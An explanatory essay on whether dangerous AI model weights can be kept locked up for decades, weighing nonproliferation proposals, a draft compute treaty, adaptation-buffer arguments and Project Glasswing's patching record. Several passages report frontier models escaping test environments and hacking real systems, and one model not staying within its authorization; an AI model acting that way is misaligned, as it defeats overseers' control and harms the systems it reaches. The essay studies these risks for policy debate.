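# Can dangerous AI model weights be kept locked up permanently?

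## What locking up model weights means

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. When someone types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, a computer turns the question into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other. Anyone with the file and enough computers to run the model can use it without permission from the company that made it.

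Some people who work on AI safety think that a few models have, or soon will have, abilities that would let a small group do enormous harm. Weight non-proliferation is a proposal for a few secured organizations to keep the weights of such models and never let them out. The name comes from nuclear policy, where a handful of states hold the weapons and try to stop others from getting them. But methods for building AI keep improving, which makes a model of any given ability cheaper to build. Even if the weights never leak, hundreds of other organizations may in time be able to build equally capable models themselves. People disagree about whether keeping the weights locked up would still be useful by then.

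### Weights, training and inference

The largest AI models now have trillions of weights, more than the billions given in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, or about 1.4 terabytes after compression that stores each number less precisely. A large consumer hard drive can hold either version. Ordinary home graphics cards cannot run the model, but a single server with eight recent data-centre chips should be able to run the compressed version.

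Training finds the values of the weights, which start out random. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program measures how far off the prediction was. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little that way. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well, and predicting all kinds of text well requires a working grasp of grammar, chemistry and computer code.

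Developers then train the model further on tasks, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with help from more than 100 experts, finds that improvements increasingly come from this later stage. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier K3 model with much more of this later training.

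Inference means running the finished weights to get answers, and one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. Only about 104 billion of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are used to produce any one token. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active weight, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 104 billion × 1,000, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. In training, each token takes about six operations per active weight, because the program also has to work backwards through the model to find which way to adjust each weight. If the main training run covered 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess but an ordinary size for a large model, it took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as about 90 billion such answers.

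Long answers narrow the gap. If the model works through a hard problem for 100,000 tokens, the training run equals only 900 million such answers. But the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, failed experiments and salaries, which are costs that the company training the model bears and someone who copies the file avoids paying.

### Open and closed models

Users reach a closed model only through its owner's service. The owner sees their requests, can refuse some of them, and can ban customers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

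An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for the training data. Someone who downloads such a model can run and change it, but could not rebuild it from scratch.

Changing a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training that starts from the finished weights and costs little compared with the original training run. The French company Mistral gave its Large 4 model three extra weeks of reinforcement learning before releasing the weights, and says the model improved at coding and cyber defence (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026).

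Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are refusals trained into the weights, so they are copied with the file, although anyone who has the file can remove them. Others are filters that run alongside the model on the company's servers, which someone who copies the weights does not get. Mistral warned that users who host Large 4 themselves must supply their own protection.

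Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relies heavily on filters. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. The public is therefore already using weights that hold the restricted abilities, and software on Anthropic's servers blocks those abilities. A thief who stole the weights would not be bound by that software, so limiting what a model will do for its users depends on keeping its weights secure.

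### The frontier and a fixed capability

The frontier means the most capable models at a given time. Staying at the frontier gets more expensive each year because developers keep adding computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investments.

A fixed capability is a set level of ability that does not change as the best models improve. A hypothetical example is the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A model would have to find a flaw in the software that runs the substations, write code that exploits it, and guide someone with no training through the rest. The task does not get harder when better models appear, so whether a model can do it does not depend on how it compares with newer ones.

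The first model over that line would be a frontier model, which only a few companies could afford to train. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $1 billion and that better methods and chips halve the cost every year. Training a model with the same ability would cost about $31 million after five years and about $1 million after ten, which a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could pay. Frontier models may by then cost a hundred times as much to train, but a model with the original ability would be just as dangerous to the grid.

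Customer prices are already moving in this direction, though they are a loose guide to training costs. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Five months later, it charged $8 and $40 for the improved Fable 5.2.

The grid can change over ten years. If its operators find and repair the flaws, a model that was dangerous in the first year may be harmless in the tenth. If they leave the old equipment in place, the model is still as dangerous, and far more people can build one. Much of the disagreement about locking up weights is about which of these will happen.

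### What counts as dangerous

The three main harms in this debate are cyberattacks, biological weapons, and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues class the first two as malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses a model to help cause harm. They class loss of control as a malfunction, in which an AI system acts outside human direction.

Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This is far from showing that a novice could make a pathogen, but the developers acted anyway because the harm would be so large.

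The evidence on hacking is firmer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its models on its own scale. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and the lighter Sol, reached "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry. In one internal test, OpenAI had its models try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its engine. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

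Locking up weights protects less well against loss of control. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Their developers held the weights at the time. Restricting access to the weights limits how many people can run such a model carelessly, but it doesn't prevent the holder from being careless.

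### What counts as permanent

In this debate, "permanent" means lasting for decades. A company that locked up a model in 2026 would still have to guard it in 2046 or 2056, through changes of owner, staff and government. The file does not degrade, so a copy that got out in the twentieth year would work as well as one that got out in the first.

The steps companies have taken so far are all delays. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because, among other faults, it did not reliably stay within its authorization, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its newest model by six weeks and limit its own employees' use of it. Johnson quotes him as willing to wait longer if safety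 work has not gone well enough by January.

A delay succeeds if defenders use the extra months or years to fix the weaknesses an attacker would target, even if the capability then spreads everywhere. A permanent lock has to hold the whole time, so it fails if somebody steals the weights, an owner publishes them, a rival copies the model by training on its answers, another group trains an equal model from scratch, or any other producer is less careful than the first.

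### Who holds what in late 2026

The strongest closed weights belong mainly to four American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the top ten models on Arena in the third week of November all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic; the highest-ranked Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3, was 22nd. Arena ranks models by having people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, so it is a poor guide to dangerous abilities.

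Open models come much closer to closed ones on tests of ability. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-weight Large 4 at about the same time. American companies publish weights too. Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model in December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

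Several people have estimated how long open models lag behind closed ones. Hugging Face's autumn report found that leading open models match a closed model's score on some tests two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses one fixed version of a composite test score and measures the time between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first closed model on public sale that scored as well. By his count, as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, and most open models are two to six months behind.

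These gaps are in general ability, and the gaps in dangerous abilities may differ. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, a hacking test, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, it scores 20.7, compared with 34.5 and 42.4. Part of the shortfall is deliberate. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training. Moonshot says the released model solves 81% of the problems on one of its own hacking tests, a modest drop from the 90.5% solved by a version without that restriction. In Moonshot's own results, V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, solves 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's restriction did not keep the ability out of a competitor's model.

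Closed developers hold back much the same things from the general public. Anthropic's filters on Fable block requests for penetration testing (trial break-ins), exploit writing and most biology research, and pass them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reserved the full hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra for a limited group of testers. OpenAI tightened the default limits again for GPT-6.2.

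Companies also have models that no customer has used. On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think some unreleased models are too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that people inside the companies had begun debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

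## The case for keeping dangerous weights locked up indefinitely

The main case for locking up weights is that terrorists, criminals and small hostile states could run a dangerous model if they had the file. The best-known version of this case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI companies. Its proposal is based on how governments keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists.

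### Chips, secrets and safeguards

The proposal has three parts. One is compute security, which means knowing where every high-end AI chip is and preventing smuggling. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip can also estimate its own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from how long signals take to travel between it and known landmarks. It could then shut itself down if it was in the wrong country.

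Information security means guarding the weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare published weights to a published bioweapon recipe, which anyone can use from then on. They want protection against well-funded terrorists and against employees who would leak weights on principle. They don't ask companies to keep out the spy agencies of the strongest states. They think that would take years and drive away talent, since at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of models as skilled as an expert virologist.

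AI security covers models that the public can use through a company's service. It includes trained refusals, filters and identity checks, so a verified virologist can get answers that an anonymous user cannot. Companies that make DNA to order already do something similar when they refuse orders for known pathogens.

The comparison with fissile material and chemical precursors is mainly about chips. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a chemical weapon needs particular ingredients, all physical materials that inspectors can count and customs officers can stop. AI chips are physical too, and very few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that more compute makes a model more capable, much as more fissile material makes a bigger explosion. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests.

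The comparison between compute and uranium gets weaker with time. Physics sets a minimum on the uranium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given capability has kept falling, and nobody knows where it will stop. The correlation between compute and capability is good evidence that more compute increases capability, but not that a capability which takes a huge data centre in 2026 will still take one in 2046.

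### The argument step by step

The argument for an indefinite lock has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people would kill on a huge scale if they could.
2. A single success could be catastrophic.
3. Defences may not catch up, even after many years.
4. So governments and companies must deny such people the means, with no end date.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim about intent with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, but its attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with a capable AI system might choose a deadlier weapon and make fewer mistakes. The worst case is a pathogen, because it copies itself and a small release can become a pandemic. The Black Death, which occurred naturally, killed roughly half of Europe's population.

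The claim about defence is the most contested. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a cure takes much longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread, and that many known viruses still have no cure. In cybersecurity, they point to power and water systems that run on unpatched software for years or decades, sometimes because the system can't stop for an update or the supplier has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, resists attacks better. The argument is therefore stronger for biology than for most hacking.

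Suppose each organization that holds the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness. With five holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty years is about 1%. With 5,000 holders, it is over 99.9%. But if better defences cut each holder's yearly chance to 1 in 10 million, the twenty-year chance with 5,000 holders would also be about 1%. The case for keeping the weights locked up indefinitely therefore depends on defences never getting that good.

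Most critics accept that such people exist and that one engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe. Supporters of open release tend to reject the claim about defence because they expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Others reject the conclusion. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks dangerous abilities will spread anyway and that governments should use the delay to prepare.

Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to Toner on this than their comparison with uranium suggests. They write that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use", and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. A supporter of an indefinite lock accepts these premises but adds that the preparation might fail. If ten years of work on vaccines and masks still left people defenceless against an engineered virus, publishing the weights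 in the tenth year would be as dangerous as in the first. On this view, the weights should stay locked up until defenders can show that their defences would work, which may never happen for some weapons.

### Why secret weights may not be enough

Locking up existing weights doesn't stop anyone from training new ones. Chip controls prevent that only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of chips. The stricter version of this view therefore also includes limits on chips and research, which tighten as methods improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early version of this idea.

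The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has since produced a much more detailed plan. Its researchers think that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will probably cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

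The treaty aims to stop anyone from building such a system, rather than to guard weights that already exist. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using open models that have already been released, so the treaty limits only how much further those models can be trained. But anyone who wants to keep a dangerous ability in a few hands for decades would need many of the same measures.

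| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and an international body can monitor it |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chips in one cluster | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025 | Owners must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

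The H100 is a data-centre chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. The ban starts far below the strongest models of 2026. By the rough estimate given earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro's main training run took about 19 times the limit. MIRI defends the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

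### Lowering the limits

The limits have to tighten over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to tempt most people. After four years of threefold improvement, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in nine days. After ten years, one H100 could do it in under five hours. MIRI has since said that recent progress looks much faster than threefold a year.

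According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Even a slow home computer would therefore need only about two days. Progress may well slow down before then, but this arithmetic explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They warn that ordinary computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous.

The draft would restrict research on cheaper training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their job changes, and place auditors inside some organizations. The draft calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but describes it as unavoidable here.

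The proposal also includes a way to lower the limits. An international technical body would test models trained within the rules to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. If the results were alarming, the body's director could immediately cut the training limits, shrink the largest permitted cluster or widen the research ban. The change would need the Executive Council's approval to last more than thirty days. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

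The veto makes it hard for one government to weaken the treaty, but also hard to keep the treaty strong. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the two governments would have to agree on a large cut about once a year, and either could let an emergency cut lapse to protect its own companies.

The chip limit also can't fall much further. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of under 100 chips to be quite hard to find, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. One reader of MIRI's explanation considered the possibility that 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours of work for one H100, is enough to build a superintelligence. The reader thought that nobody could enforce a ban at that level and that a good plan therefore shouldn't depend on one.

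The whole scheme therefore depends on the research ban, which allows the limits to stay roughly where they are. Without it, they would soon reach a level that nobody can police. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they see no political will for it. They would keep it in force until safety researchers had a record of solving the relevant problems over several years, which they think might take decades.

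### Using the strongest models against newcomers

Another answer to falling training costs is that the leading models also improve. Someone who builds a 2026-level model in 2036 would face defenders with 2036 models. Those defenders could use their models to search chip sales, electricity use and network traffic for signs of an unauthorized training run, and stop it.

Parts of this idea already appear in both proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training data or attacking its data centres' cooling systems. They also suggest AI inspectors that would read a site's code and report only whether it was breaking the rules, which they think could help if AI development comes to need less compute. Scher and colleagues would let states impose sanctions on anyone trying to build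 superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty, and use cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort.

This might work against a government or a large company, which needs a visible data centre and has a lot to lose. It works much less well against a small group with a few chips. An AI inspector can examine a site only if somebody lets it in, and a small training run leaves few traces outside. Threats are also less effective against such groups. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can do because terrorists are less predictable than states and harder to deter. Enforcement would have to depend almost entirely on detection, which would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway.

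Keeping the leaders ahead also conflicts with MIRI's plan. It requires them to keep training stronger models, which MIRI wants them to stop doing because a stronger model might escape human control. A supporter of the indefinite lock therefore has to choose between halting the leaders' training, which lets newcomers catch up if methods leak or improve in secret, and letting it continue, which keeps the lead but adds the danger of the leaders' own models.

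### What a permanent lock requires

In either version, the lock has to prevent each of the failures named earlier for decades, which gives five conditions:

- **No theft.** Nobody outside the trusted organizations copies the file, whether by hacking, bribery or getting a job there.
- **No release.** No holder publishes the weights, on purpose or by accident.
- **No copying through answers.** Nobody trains an equally dangerous model on the locked model's answers.
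- **No cheap retraining.** Training an equal model from scratch stays out of reach for everyone outside the group.
- **Restraint by every capable producer.** Every company and government that can build such a model locks it up too.

All five conditions have to hold because an attacker needs only one copy, from any source. Perfect security at one company doesn't help if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. If each condition had a 99% chance of holding in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would last twenty years would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

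Cheap retraining would make the other four conditions harder to meet, even if the original holders do everything right. The number of producers might grow from five to several hundred. Each new producer would have to choose restraint, and each would have a file that somebody could steal, staff who might publish it, and perhaps customers who could copy the model through its answers.

Some failures do less damage than others. If a rival superpower stole the weights and guarded them just as well, terrorists would be no closer to getting them, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues are willing to tolerate that risk. But the rival's security and restraint would then have to last for decades too.

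## The case that secrecy can only buy time

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts most of the case for locking up dangerous weights, including that society can't yet reliably stop terrorists from using them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She thinks a serious attempt would fail, and would greatly restrict people's freedom in the process.

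Her reason is that the policy has the wrong target. A government can learn who is closest to building superhuman AI by watching the few companies with the largest data centres, but to stop novices from making smallpox it has to control a fixed level of AI capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb had kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track the large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would get more invasive and catch a smaller share of bomb-makers. Chip controls have the same problem. Toner thinks they could limit how many companies can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

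### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative starts from what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power companies could rework their security with help from the government. Health agencies could stockpile masks, fund vaccines that work against many viruses, and watch more closely for outbreaks. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples of the scale she has in mind.

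She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private and publishing equally capable ones months or years later. The other is to anticipate the ability earlier. Uplift trials, which some AI companies run, can give early warning by comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

Suppose that in January 2028 a company builds the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid, and that by January 2029 anyone can download an equally capable one. Grid operators then have a buffer of twelve months to prepare. Delaying the downloadable model by six months would give them eighteen, as would a test in July 2027 showing that the ability was on its way. Doing both would give them two years. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens,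 because OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

Toner therefore supports a good deal of secrecy, but only for a limited time. She suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation want much the same thing. When she presses them, they often say they want a delay of a year or two, or that they worry mainly about AI takeover. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights locked up indefinitely, although they also describe non-proliferation as a way to give governments time. She mainly disagrees with people who would keep weights locked up after the buffer ends because the defences still don't work.

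She makes two exceptions to her argument. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of superintelligent systems, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances. A new technique might also suddenly turn models that are already public into much better hackers, leaving almost no time to prepare. But very fast progress would also undermine a permanent lock, since better methods would make an equally capable model cheaper to build sooner.

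Her other exception is AI takeover. Toner is much less hopeful that people could adapt to it, since they have often adapted when new tools fell into the wrong hands but have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore covers misuse by people and does not weaken the case for halting frontier training.

### Why the lock gets harder to keep

RAND, an American non-profit research organization, published an economic version of this argument in August 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026). In it, an actor such as a company, a criminal group or a government wants a capability when its value to them is higher than the cost of getting it, so more actors want it as the cost falls. The regime (the governments and companies enforcing the lock) tolerates some of these actors and has to stop the rest. The number it has to stop keeps growing even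 if nobody changes the policy, and the regime fails if stopping them takes more work than it can sustain.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. The cost starts at $1 billion and falls tenfold every two years.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors willing to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 |
| 2 | $100 million | 100 |
| 4 | $10 million | 1,000 |
| 6 | $1 million | 10,000 |

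A regime that can watch 500 actors copes in year 2 but has failed by year 4. One that can watch 5,000 has failed by year 6, so ten times the capacity delays failure by two years. Most of the 10,000 actors may be banks, hospitals and software companies that mean no harm, but the regime still has to check them to find the few that do.

Raising the cost also buys time. If export controls tripled the price for everyone, each milestone in the table would come about a year later. Slowing the fall in cost helps more. If the cost fell tenfold every four years instead of every two, the same regimes would last until year 8 and year 12.

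According to Sytsma, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. In the example, the regime fails because the price keeps falling, many more actors want the ability at each lower price, and each extra actor takes up more of the regime's capacity. Governments can act on the price and on the cost of watching people, but they can do much less about how many people would want the ability if it were cheap. These conditions come from the example rather than from Sytsma's model, but his advice concerns the same two levers: tools that raise the cost of acquisition, and kinds of enforcement that stay affordable as the number of actors rises.

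Screening DNA orders is one kind of enforcement that might stay manageable. A model can explain how to make a virus, but an attacker still needs physical materials. Fairly few companies make DNA to order, and checking them takes about the same effort whether a hundred people or ten thousand have the model. Sytsma expects such inputs to remain scarce and governable after the models no longer are, and he wants governments to use the time they gain to build controls on those inputs. His advice suits biology better than hacking, because a hacker needs little beyond a computer and a connection, so defenders have to repair the software itself.

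A control can also make things worse. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between channels that governments can monitor and channels they can't. If identity checks make a monitored service slow and expensive, for instance, some customers may download an open model instead, and nobody will see what they do with it.

The framework implies that containment gets harder over time, but it doesn't predict when containment will fail. It also doesn't give a company any reason to publish its own weights. Guarding one file costs about the same whether ten or ten thousand other actors could build an equal model. Stopping those actors becomes more expensive as their number grows, and once they have built equal models, guarding the file does very little to protect the public.

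### A few months at most

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that non-proliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. Nuclear controls needed decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that open models follow closely behind closed ones. That comparison is mostly about general ability, though, and the delay for a particular dangerous ability could be longer.

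They call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that makes training much cheaper could break it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. Hendrycks and colleagues might reply that they propose three kinds of protection: control of chips, secrecy and safeguards. But extra protections help only if one still works when another fails, and strict control of chips does nothing about a model that somebody has already published.

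Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the controls to grow. To contain dangerous models for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, then public access to closed ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects people, unlike a model that can design a pathogen, but it does show that governments can misjudge which software is too dangerous to share.

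A delay of a few months is worth little if nobody uses the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) formally models the choice between controlled access and broad release. In the model, the share of an adversary's harm that still happens under controlled access is λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the yearly rate at which the adversary gets the capability anyway and ρ is the rate at which society discounts future harm. With a discount rate of 5%, withholding prevents half of the harm if the adversary takes twenty years on average to get the capability, about 9% if it takes two years, and about 2% if it takes six months.

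The calculation assumes that the adversary does the same damage every year once they have the capability. If defenders use the delay to close the weaknesses for good, a short delay could prevent most of the harm. But withholding also slows down defenders who don't have access, and the faster adversaries catch up, the better broad release looks. The calculation covers casual misuse separately, so withholding may still be worthwhile to keep the weights from people who would never build or steal a model themselves.

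For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their main precedent is software security. For years, programs that feed random input into other software until it breaks have found bugs faster than people can. These programs are free, and defenders have used them well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in technology were rough, and that teenagers once brought down major websites. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are in real danger now.

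They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to a few AI companies is far easier to issue. This is as much a problem for their own proposal as for their opponents'. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that governments will act before a first disaster. He thinks the public resents paying to prepare for a threat and overreacts once it has struck. He hopes that small attacks will come first and provoke a response, since AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But he concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so the small attacks may never come.

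### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest test of whether defenders will use a head start began in April 2026. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Instead of putting it on sale, Anthropic gave access to a selected group through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

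Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included many more organizations from power, water and healthcare. Those industries often run old equipment that is hard to update, and most of them missed the project's first two months.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in the first month or so Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. One flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed it.

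Repairs went well where a company owned the code and had staff to work on it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, up from 206 in June. By then, though, Microsoft had also launched its own AI system for finding bugs.

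Even so, most of the flaws that partners found were still unfixed in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software added about 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The partners' figures come from only 33 organizations, which had released just over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). That is about seven patches for every hundred flaws, although one patch can fix several.

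Open-source projects did worse, because volunteers maintain many of them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the newest count, 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 confirmed patches. The two counts cover different sets of flaws, but maintainers had fixed only about one in seven in the first and one in eight in the second.

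Outside researchers found even fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked the public ledger in which Anthropic lists part of its findings. By 9 November Anthropic had reported a total of 37,966 findings. It had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 of them since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The records are unreliable, though. In September the ledger showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

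Many of the unfixed findings may not matter. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had called 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Others were duplicates or mistakes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. So the share of dangerous flaws still open is probably smaller than it appears from the raw numbers, but volunteers have to read every report to identify the dangerous flaws.

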